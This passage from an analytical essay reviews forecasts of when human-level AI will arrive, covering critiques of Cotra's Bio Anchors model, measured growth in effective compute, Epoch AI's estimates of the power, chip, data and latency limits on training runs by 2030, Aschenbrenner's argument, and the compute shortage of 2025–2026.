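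Such an upper bound holds only if the method it assumes would work, and the two men disagreed about that. Yudkowsky suspected that scaling a GPT model up to the size of a brain would stop bringing improvements soon after GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. He thought the assumption that such a model would reach human-level intelligence was probably false. Karnofsky considered a slightly modified version of that assumption "tentative and probably true". He didn't expect the exact GPT design to succeed, but he thought something close to it was a strong candidate, given enough compute and decades of further work.

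They also disagreed about how soon researchers would replace deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Karnofsky pointed out that deep learning had produced most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly a decade. Researchers had changed methods more often before 2012, but he thought this was probably because they were making less progress. He saw no reason to be confident that a new approach would dominate by 2040.

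Karnofsky thought past forecasts fit Platt's law only loosely. People who used Cotra's report also reached different dates. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people with medians of 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he took to be 2010 to 2020. He argued that it would look impressive if transformative AI arrived by 2060, because most people in 1988 thought such AI was nowhere close. He acknowledged that none of this showed Bio Anchors to be correct.

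### Shulman's case for putting compute first

Carl Shulman, who had co-written the 2010 paper on what would follow if software came late, also defended Cotra's emphasis on hardware. He treated AI progress as the product of compute, human research effort and time, and included time because some steps have to happen in sequence. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few. He argued that hardware accounted for more of the progress under plausible ways of dividing the credit. Some software progress came from having more compute for experiments. He thought a forecaster should include all three inputs but put the most work into the one that changes most.

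Shulman thought this approach would narrow the range of dates even if nobody knew the exact requirement. The history of evolution rules out most of the very highest requirements, and human-level AI is unlikely to run on less compute than an insect's brain. Between these limits, developers are more likely to reach the required amount in years when compute grows quickly. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the 18 orders of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^41 FLOP, the chance of reaching it is 5.6% a year when compute grows tenfold a year, and about 0.6% a year when it grows tenfold a decade. On this reasoning, a large share of the probability falls within the present boom, and the yearly chance should drop if hardware stagnates.

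One objection is that a small amount of research effort may have produced ideas that no amount of compute could replace. A chess comparison by Paul Christiano gives some support to both sides. He asked what would have helped a team win the 1995 world computer chess championship more cheaply. Modern software would have cut the cost of compute about 50-fold, and modern hardware well over a thousandfold. But no realistic amount of compute would have brought the 1995 winner up to the level of 2015 programs. Hardware therefore contributes more than software to matching an old result, but less to matching a new one. Nobody has achieved human-level AI yet, so the second comparison is more relevant to forecasting it.

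### Whether the forecast depends on Moore's law

According to Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of it, even enough to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The biology then has little effect on whether human-level AI arrives this century.

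The objection is largely correct with Cotra's inputs, because if prices stopped falling in 2030, the median requirements of half her anchors would be out of reach this century.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also criticized Cotra's assumption that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, because it had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade. The post gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too early. It also pointed out that she used single numbers for the growth rates, so her final probabilities left out uncertainty about them. Including that uncertainty would have widened the forecast in both directions.

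Alexander answers Nostalgebraist that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful for calculating when AI will arrive if they hold. The comparison is too generous, because a large meteor strike is very unlikely, while chip progress had already slowed in the decade before Cotra wrote. He argues more convincingly that human-level AI is now on course to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case a later breakdown wouldn't affect the date. So far, the price of computation has also fallen faster than Cotra or her critics expected, halving about every 1.7 years since 2023 by Epoch AI's figures.

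### What the superforecasters got wrong

The superforecasters whose growth rates moved the Bio Anchors median to about 2090 took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, and 31 or 32 of the superforecasters answered each question that Hadshar used. Hadshar ran the model with their median answers and also with the most aggressive and most conservative ends of their ranges.

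| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

All four rows use Cotra's estimate of the training requirement, because the tournament had no question about it. The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted her estimate. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when organizers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The question defined transformative AI by whether there is a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak.

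The gap between Cotra and the superforecasters came mostly from how they estimated spending. She worked backwards from what large companies could afford, while many of the superforecasters took current costs and applied a modest multiplier. They mentioned in their summaries that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Some also used old price data and so predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did. Part of the difference in prices arose because the question asked for a chip's retail price, and large buyers pay much less.

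By 2023, price-performance was outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024, and at least one training run had cost more than their median forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024. That total covers several models, so the largest run cost less, but Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was probably closer. The 2090 date therefore deserves little weight, since it depends mainly on spending growing slowly, which it didn't. The superforecasters did better on algorithmic progress. They expected the compute needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra assumed for transformative AI.

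### How fast effective compute has grown

Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors in 2023. It estimated the training requirement the same way, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Alexander applies most of Crox's criticisms to Cotra too.

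By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold a year. They were close on spending and the price of computation. Their largest mistake was expecting methods to improve by about 30% a year, when the Epoch AI estimate that Crox used was 200%, a threefold gain. They also made a smaller mistake by ignoring the trend toward longer training runs.

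Alexander estimates that human-level AI needs about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the AI of 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is 12 / log₁₀(g) years. Growth of 3.6-fold a year gives a wait of about 22 years, until 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold gives about 12 years, until 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and shortens the wait to 13 years, which accounts for nine of the ten years' difference. When Crox put all the new figures into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030.

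The figure of 3.6 may overstate the long-run growth Cotra expected. Her rates for the years after 2025, including a 30% annual improvement in methods, multiply to only about 2.4 a year. At that pace, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 31 years, ending close to her median of 2050. She expected faster growth before 2025 because she thought spending on the largest training run would rise from about $1 million to $1 billion. Her inputs put the largest run of 2025 at 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs have now likely passed 10^26, so her hardware forecast was roughly right for the first five years.

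All these waits rest on the demanding assumption that growth stays constant. Twelve years at 10.7-fold a year would require about 3 million times as much physical compute and methods about 370,000 times as efficient. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra had limited the improvement in methods to a thousandfold. At threefold a year, methods would have reached that limit by 2026. If they stopped improving there and physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the total wait would be 16 years instead of 12.

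Faster growth from other sources also makes the forecast less dependent on Moore's law. If computing prices stopped falling, the wait would lengthen from 31 years to 45 with Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, but only from 12 years to 14 at the measured rates. The forecast remains less dependent on Moore's law only while developers can keep increasing their spending.

### Whether the anchors still matter

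The choice of anchor also matters less. The next table compares the dates from the previous section with the dates at 10.7-fold growth. The calculation starts from the 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 used in 2020 and leaves out every ceiling.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Date with Cotra's inputs | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2028 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2036 | 2028 |
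| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2043 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2063 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2078 | 2037 |

With Cotra's inputs, the evolution anchor puts transformative AI 42 years later than the short-horizon anchor does. At the measured rate of growth, the gap is nine years. Yudkowsky's complaint about biology therefore matters less in practice, because even a very large error in the compute requirement now moves the date by only a few years. It would matter more if growth slowed.

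The table also puts the lifetime anchor's median in the past, and transformative AI hasn't arrived. This counts against the anchor, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%. Alexander thinks the data rule out the short-horizon anchor as well, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours. This seems premature, because Cotra's horizon describes the training data, not the length of the tasks a finished system can do. Language models learn first from next-word prediction, which has a very short horizon, and they can now do work that takes people hours. If anything, this suggests short-horizon training goes further than she expected. Effective compute also hasn't yet reached the short-horizon median.

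### Whether a new method arrived

Alexander sees no sign yet of the kind of shift in methods that Yudkowsky predicted. Performance has mostly kept improving smoothly with compute. The main break in the trend came around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more compute while working on an answer, and Alexander considers it too small to explain Cotra's error. AI systems have also gone well beyond GPT-4. This doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky's guess about a plateau, because the guess assumed scaling up the exact GPT design with 2021 training methods, and developers have changed both.

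Yudkowsky was also right that even a small change within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it made training cheaper by more than a factor of two every two years. At threefold a year, training becomes nine times cheaper in two years. But these gains were steady enough for Cotra's model to handle, and with the right rate it would have given roughly the dates that forecasters now discuss. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s, and they recommend that independent researchers routinely check such models against outcomes.

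Nostalgebraist had also noticed how little evidence Cotra had for her rate of algorithmic progress, though only as a side point. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, later predicted that methods would improve faster than she assumed, and thought the model was overconfident because it treated this rate as fixed. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

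### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Cotra's main source was an image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured progress against AlexNet, the best program of 2012. They also cited software for linear programming, a type of optimization problem, which had doubled in speed every 13 months on the same hardware.

Later estimates are much higher. The last column shows how long methods would take to improve a thousandfold at each rate.

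| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 1.2 to 1.4 | 20 to 35 years |
| Superforecasters in 2022, for image classification | 1.5 | 16 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, for image classification | 1.7 | 13 years |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 2.5 | 7.5 years |
| Epoch AI, as used by Crox | 3 | 6.3 years |
| Estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues | 6 | 3.9 years |
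| Highest recent estimates | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of task. Alexander reports that measured progress can vary by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while the most advanced language models still had a lot of room for improvement. Estimates also depend on the size of the training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer saves more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a researcher who compares large runs would measure faster progress.

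The estimates of 16 to 60 probably differ from the estimate of 3 mainly in what they count. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can copy methods that others have already tested, and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Both greatly reduce the compute needed to catch up, especially if the larger model's compute isn't counted. They help less when a developer is the first to reach a new level, and a forecast of the first human-level AI needs the rate for that developer.

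As a rough check, if physical compute has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2020, sixfold progress in methods a year would cover Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude by 2029, and 16-fold to 60-fold progress would cover them between 2025 and 2027. At the 60-fold rate, human-level AI should already exist, so either the requirement is larger than Alexander assumes or those rates don't apply to the most advanced systems.

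## Epoch AI's estimate of how far chips and power can stretch by 2030

Forecasts of human-level AI around 2030 assume that compute will keep growing about as fast as it has since 2020. That would take far more chips and electricity than AI developers had in 2024, when Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year and had reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years at that rate would bring it to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, or 10,000 times what GPT-4 used. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be technically possible, but didn't try to predict whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost.

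They looked at four constraints and estimated the largest run that each would allow by 2030. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
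| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | Two to nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. A token is a word or part of a word.

Epoch AI does not sell chips or electricity, though OpenAI has paid it to develop a mathematics benchmark. The study's acknowledgments include Cotra and Shulman, whose arguments depend on how fast compute grows.

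### From gigawatts to FLOP

The power a developer can get limits how many chips it can run at once. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,700 watts with its share of networking, cooling and other equipment. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 of these chips. They needed 27 megawatts and performed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 72 days.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large as Meta's, but Epoch AI expected it to need only about 200 times as much power. Chips had been getting 1.28 times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of four by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the power needed again. Training runs were also getting longer, and a run three times as long as Meta's needs a third of the power for the same computation. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts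 (GW), roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

The same assumptions show how much training one gigawatt can support in 2030:

1. One gigawatt divided by 1,700 watts is enough for about 590,000 H100s.
2. Chips four times as efficient would do the work of 2.35 million H100s on the same power.
3. An H100 performs 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, and training runs achieve about 40% of that. The total is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
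4. Over 216 days, three times the length of Meta's run, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

No single site had close to 6 GW of power in 2024. Aluminum smelters, among the most power-intensive industrial plants, use at most about 1 GW, and all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, had about 5 GW combined. The researchers thought one campus might get 5 GW by 2030, enough for a training run of 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, or slightly more if the run lasts 300 days.

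A developer could also spread a run over several sites. To estimate the power available, the researchers started from the roughly 40 GW that US data centers could draw in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might control a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run. That would be about 8 GW, enough for about 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP.

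The 30 GW figure is uncertain because it is the difference between total data center capacity and what non-AI data centers use. If total data center capacity grew by 10% a year, AI would get 11 GW and the largest training run would get about 3 GW. If it grew by 30% a year, AI would get 133 GW and the largest training run would get about 35 GW.

The 80% also looks too high, given how little of OpenAI's compute went to final training runs in 2024. A later paper, summarized in Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power. If the leading company put a third of its power into one run instead of 80%, the run would have 3.3 GW, enough for 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is well below 2 × 10^29, but if compute grows fourfold a year, it would make up the difference in about five months.

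### Chip packaging and memory

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most AI chips. It prints processors on silicon wafers, then joins each one to stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, in a step known as advanced packaging. Packaging lines and this memory were scarce in 2024, and memory makers had sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026. Wafers were not scarce, since the two million H100s expected that year would take up only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of that generation.

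Epoch AI expected production of AI processors to grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and memory, and the speed of new chips to rise by about 44% a year. In its middle projection, a single developer could use about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 9 × 10^29 FLOP in a little over four months. A training run that stayed on trend would need only about 16 million of them for six months. If TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI chips, the limit would rise about tenfold.

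### Data and the square of the dataset

A bigger model also needs more text to learn from. The study uses a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, which recommends about 20 tokens for each parameter in the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If D is the number of tokens, the model has D / 20 parameters, and

training FLOP = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D².

The compute a training run can use grows with the square of the data, so ten times as much data supports a run a hundred times as large. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, 30 times as much as the largest known training set of 2024. That is enough for a run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is smaller than the trend requires. Images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens and raise the limit to 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP, just above the trend.

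The estimate for data has the widest range of the four because nobody knows how many text tokens a picture should count as. To illustrate the upper end, the researchers start with six quadrillion tokens of text, images and video and suppose that the stock doubles by 2030. They then suppose that developers discard 80% of it as poor and train on the rest ten times, for a total of more than 20 quadrillion tokens. The estimate also assumes that pictures help a model reason, but there is little evidence that they do.

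Developers could also have models write new training data. The researchers estimate that a model that uses ten times as much compute on each answer, by reasoning step by step, answers as well as one trained with ten times as much compute. Generating a dataset this way would take about as much compute as training on it, so the total would double. But developers had not yet shown that this works for the main training of a large language model. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, training on model-written text might make models worse, since uncaught errors go into the next model.

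### The delay inside a training run

A model learns from data in batches. Thousands of chips can work on one batch in parallel, but the model has to finish each batch before it starts the next. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers one at a time, forward and then backward. Adding chips shortens each step only until the main delay is starting calculations and exchanging results.

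For each layer, the model performs four large multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each takes at least 13.7 microseconds on the hardware that Epoch AI examined, so a layer takes at least 110 microseconds per batch. The researchers round this up to 120. They then assume a nine-month training run with batches of 60 million tokens, which is rumored to be GPT-4's largest batch size.

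The largest model that can finish training in time has about 700 trillion parameters. It needs 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, or 233 million batches, which leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 830 layers. Training it takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times as much as the on-trend run. The range in the table is wider because communication is slower between servers than within one, which lowers the limit, and larger models can probably learn from larger batches, which raises it.

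The distance between data centers does little to limit the size of a training run. On an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop through the main US data center hubs, one update would take 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With the same batch size, that again allows about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Moving the updates between sites takes more network capacity than a single switch can provide, but companies can lay more fiber for a small sum compared with the cost of the chips.

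### Which constraint binds first

Epoch AI concluded that electricity would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. But it thought the power limit might be easier to raise, because many companies can build power plants and only a few can make advanced chips and memory.

Electricity also costs much less than the chips that use it, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. The researchers assumed a developer would have to pay for new gas plants with carbon capture. The plants would cost about $4,000 per H100 and the electricity for a nine-month training run about $2,000, together a fifth of the chip's $30,000 price. They expected this share to reach 40% by 2030 because computation per dollar was improving faster than computation per watt.

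Time is the harder problem. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but new plants in the United States had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transmission lines take about ten years, and transformers up to two. The researchers therefore assumed power would grow only as fast as utilities and independent analysts already forecast. That assumption is cautious, so the estimate is better read as the compute developers can probably reach than as a maximum.

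### Aschenbrenner's case for this decade or much later

If fourfold growth can last until 2030 but not much longer, human-level AI may be much more likely in this decade than in the next. Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stands to gain if investors share his view.

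Aschenbrenner used to think it was unreasonable to single out this decade as the time when human-level AI would arrive. If nobody knows what it requires, it seemed natural to spread the probability over many decades. He changed his mind when he spread it over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead, as Shulman had in defending Bio Anchors. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and more than ten over the decade, while Moore's law even in its best years had provided only 1 to 1.5 per decade.

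He then argued that the fast growth comes from gains that developers can make only once:

- Developers have gone from spending a million dollars on a model toward clusters that cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Beyond that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, at 2% a year.
- AI chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialized them for AI and switched to less precise numbers. By 2030 most of that specialization will be complete.
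- The number of researchers working on algorithms has grown quickly, but it can't keep doing so once most of the available talent already works on AI.

He concluded that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years of 2024 or "might be a long way out". 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reaches nearly the same conclusion, projecting that growth in investment and the research workforce will meet bottlenecks around 2030. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that reduce risks from AI, and that advice seems more urgent if AGI will arrive soon.

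The argument is good evidence about which years are most likely, but much weaker evidence that human-level AI will arrive in them. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.25 orders of magnitude a year from 2024 to 2030, Aschenbrenner's rate, and only doubles each year after that. If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 15 orders of magnitude, the chance of reaching it is about 8% a year until 2030 and 2% a year afterwards, which gives a 50% chance by 2030. If the requirement could lie anywhere in the next 30 orders of magnitude, the chance by 2030 falls to 25% and the median date moves to about 2055, but each year before 2030 is still four times as likely as each later year. Aschenbrenner likewise says that the single most likely year should fall around the end of the decade, but that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

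The sharp slowdown after 2030 is also less certain than the fast growth before it. Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic progress the hardest of the three sources to predict. He expects AI systems to take over AI research soon after AGI arrives. If they contribute enough before then, algorithms could keep improving quickly even if spending grows more slowly.

### Two power estimates for the same run

Aschenbrenner's chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* extends the growth in the largest training clusters to 2030:

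| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 GW |
| About 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| About 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| About 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2030 is 10,000 times as powerful as the one that trained GPT-4, so it corresponds to Epoch AI's run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. He estimates that it would need 100 GW, more than 20% of US electricity production, while Epoch AI estimates 6 GW. He allows one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent throughout and leaves out the savings from more efficient chips, 8-bit numbers and longer runs. By the conversion above, 100 GW would support a run of 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, about 17 times what the trend requires. Arguments that use his figure to show that power will stop the trend, or that the trend will take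 over the grid, depend mostly on those omissions.

### Spending and the largest sites since 2024

Spending has so far risen at least as fast as either forecast required. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77% from $410 billion. That exceeds Aschenbrenner's guess of about $500 billion for worldwide AI investment in 2026, although some of the four companies' spending is not on AI.

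The developers' spending is growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

The largest data centers are close to Aschenbrenner's schedule. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, and his table lists 1 gigawatt for about 2026. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. If training runs also get 20% longer each year, as the 2024 study assumed, the largest run possible at one site grows 3.9-fold a year, almost exactly the study's rate.

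The size of training runs is harder to check because companies rarely publish their training compute. Fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 implies about 8 × 10^26 in 2026, but public information shows with some confidence only that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. The largest site's 946 megawatts is enough for 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, even with chips no more efficient than H100s. That is almost five times the on-trend run, so if runs have fallen behind the trend, a lack of power at that site isn't the reason. Developers may prefer to use the chips for something else.

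The study's assumptions about the number and speed of new chips imply that the computing power sold should grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Since 2024, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Google's in-house chips are part of this growth. Broadcom, which makes them, shipped two million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

### Memory makers and the rest of the supply chain

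Buyers still can't get as many chips as they want. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand its capacity, but its customers kept asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. That would pay for almost three very large chip factories at Aschenbrenner's estimate of $20 billion each, and he thought TSMC would need dozens by the end of the decade.

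Memory may be the worst shortage. The Bulgarian news site Fakti reported that by November 2026 Micron, one of the main producers, had signed contracts for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 deliveries, and that its managers wouldn't say when supply would catch up. Its quarterly revenue had risen 379%. No memory company can build factories fast enough to raise output nearly fivefold in a year, so most of the increase presumably came from higher prices.

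The shortage has spread to ordinary computers because memory makers switched production lines from standard to high-bandwidth memory. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, a post on his personal blog, Alderson reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

Other suppliers describe similar demand. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says orders exceed supply and forecasts revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centers, has sold nearly all its capacity for 2027. These companies benefit from telling investors that demand is strong, but signed contracts are better evidence than forecasts.

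### Demand for tokens is growing faster than supply

Most of this pressure seems to come from people using AI. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce and compare this with the number people want. Epoch AI notes that articles in this series represent only their authors' views.

To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla suppose that all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, a capable open model. Output falls as the input gets longer, because the chips spend more time computing and moving data. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, roughly typical of a programming agent, they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000 they could generate 500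 million.

For demand, the authors imagine that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. That would require between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. They estimate that demand is growing about tenfold a year, based on the number of tokens that Google and other companies process, while supply grows 3.4-fold.

At those rates, demand of 4 billion tokens a second takes less than five months to overtake the 6 billion that the chips could write with 25,000-token inputs, and about a year and a half to overtake the 20 billion for short inputs. It already exceeds the supply for the longest inputs. Epoch AI has since found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the authors assumed. With that faster growth, demand takes about two years to overtake the supply for short inputs.

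Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that these figures are rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens come from small, cheap models. Demand also depends on price, and tenfold growth can't continue if providers charge more. Emberson and Sevilla expect the price of using the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

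### Shortage and ceiling

In a shortage, buyers want more than suppliers can deliver at the current price, whereas a ceiling means suppliers can't keep increasing what they deliver. Both cause high prices and long waits, so we have to look at how much suppliers ship to tell them apart. In 2026 they were shipping about 2.5 times as much computing power as a year earlier. This is a shortage caused by demand, and high prices give suppliers a reason to expand.

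A shortage can still slow the growth of training runs. A company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving current customers, and rising prices make serving them more attractive. But the companies closest to human-level AI could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

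If the supply of AI chips keeps growing on trend, electric power could become a limit. Emberson and Sevilla's 3.4 million chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. If each counts as two H100s, the world had about 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Growing 2.5-fold a year, that stock would reach about 660 million by the end of 2029. The on-trend training run of 2030 would use 16 million of them, or 2.4%. But even if all the chips were four times as efficient as an H100, they would draw about 280 GW. If half were in the United States, they would need 140 GW, nearly five times the 30 GW that the 2024 study expected to be available for AI there.

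Electricity therefore limits the total supply of compute much more tightly than it limits the largest training run. Developers could probably power the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP even if construction fell short of expectations. They would have more trouble powering the other computing assumed in the forecasts, including the experiments that lead to better methods and the millions of AI copies that would have to run before AI could replace workers across the economy.

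### Whether power and construction can keep up

In later work, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest individual training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, which is close to Epoch AI's original estimate. EPRI is a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which benefit when others expect demand to grow. Inference, which takes about a third of AI's power, is easier to supply than training because a company can run copies of a model wherever it finds electricity.

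Aschenbrenner argues that even 100 GW is feasible in the United States. *Situational Awareness* estimates that supplying that much power with natural gas would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in ten months, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He considers the turbines the harder part and blames permits and climate commitments for most of the delay. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility and a major builder of wind and solar farms, thinks pipelines would limit the use of gas and that renewable energy is more practical.

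The less optimistic forecasts concern how fast companies can build. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that the researchers expected the chips and money to be available but thought the power might not be. Alderson goes further and suspects that most announced data centers are well behind schedule because they lack power, memory, chips or construction workers. He expects shortages to get worse through 2027 and to ease in 2028, when new chip factories open. That would be a delay of a few years, and he has little evidence compared with the record of finished sites. But companies secured power for those sites some years earlier, so grid delays that begin now would show up late in that record.

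### Orders that chipmakers may be counting twice

Growth could also stop because suppliers lose confidence. In November 2026, according to Fakti, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman warned that several chipmakers were planning on enormous purchases from each of a few developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers can open only a limited number of data centers. If three chipmakers each prepare to fill the same 10 GW of sites, they will build enough capacity for 30 GW and sell a third of it. Altman still thought that demand would rise in the long run and that supply was short for now. OpenAI would benefit from a glut because it buys chips, so the warning is somewhat more credible.

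Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW of computing infrastructure by 2030, about twice what the on-trend training run needs. Young companies that Nvidia has backed may provide about a quarter of its revenue next year. If those companies can't raise money, Nvidia would lose both sales and the value of its investments.

Some of the companies that build and rent out data centers are already under financial strain. CoreWeave planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter. Its shares had fallen by a third since January, and its chief executive said it would not pursue expansion at any cost. The net debt of IREN, a smaller competitor, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, and its shares lost 42% of their value in a month.

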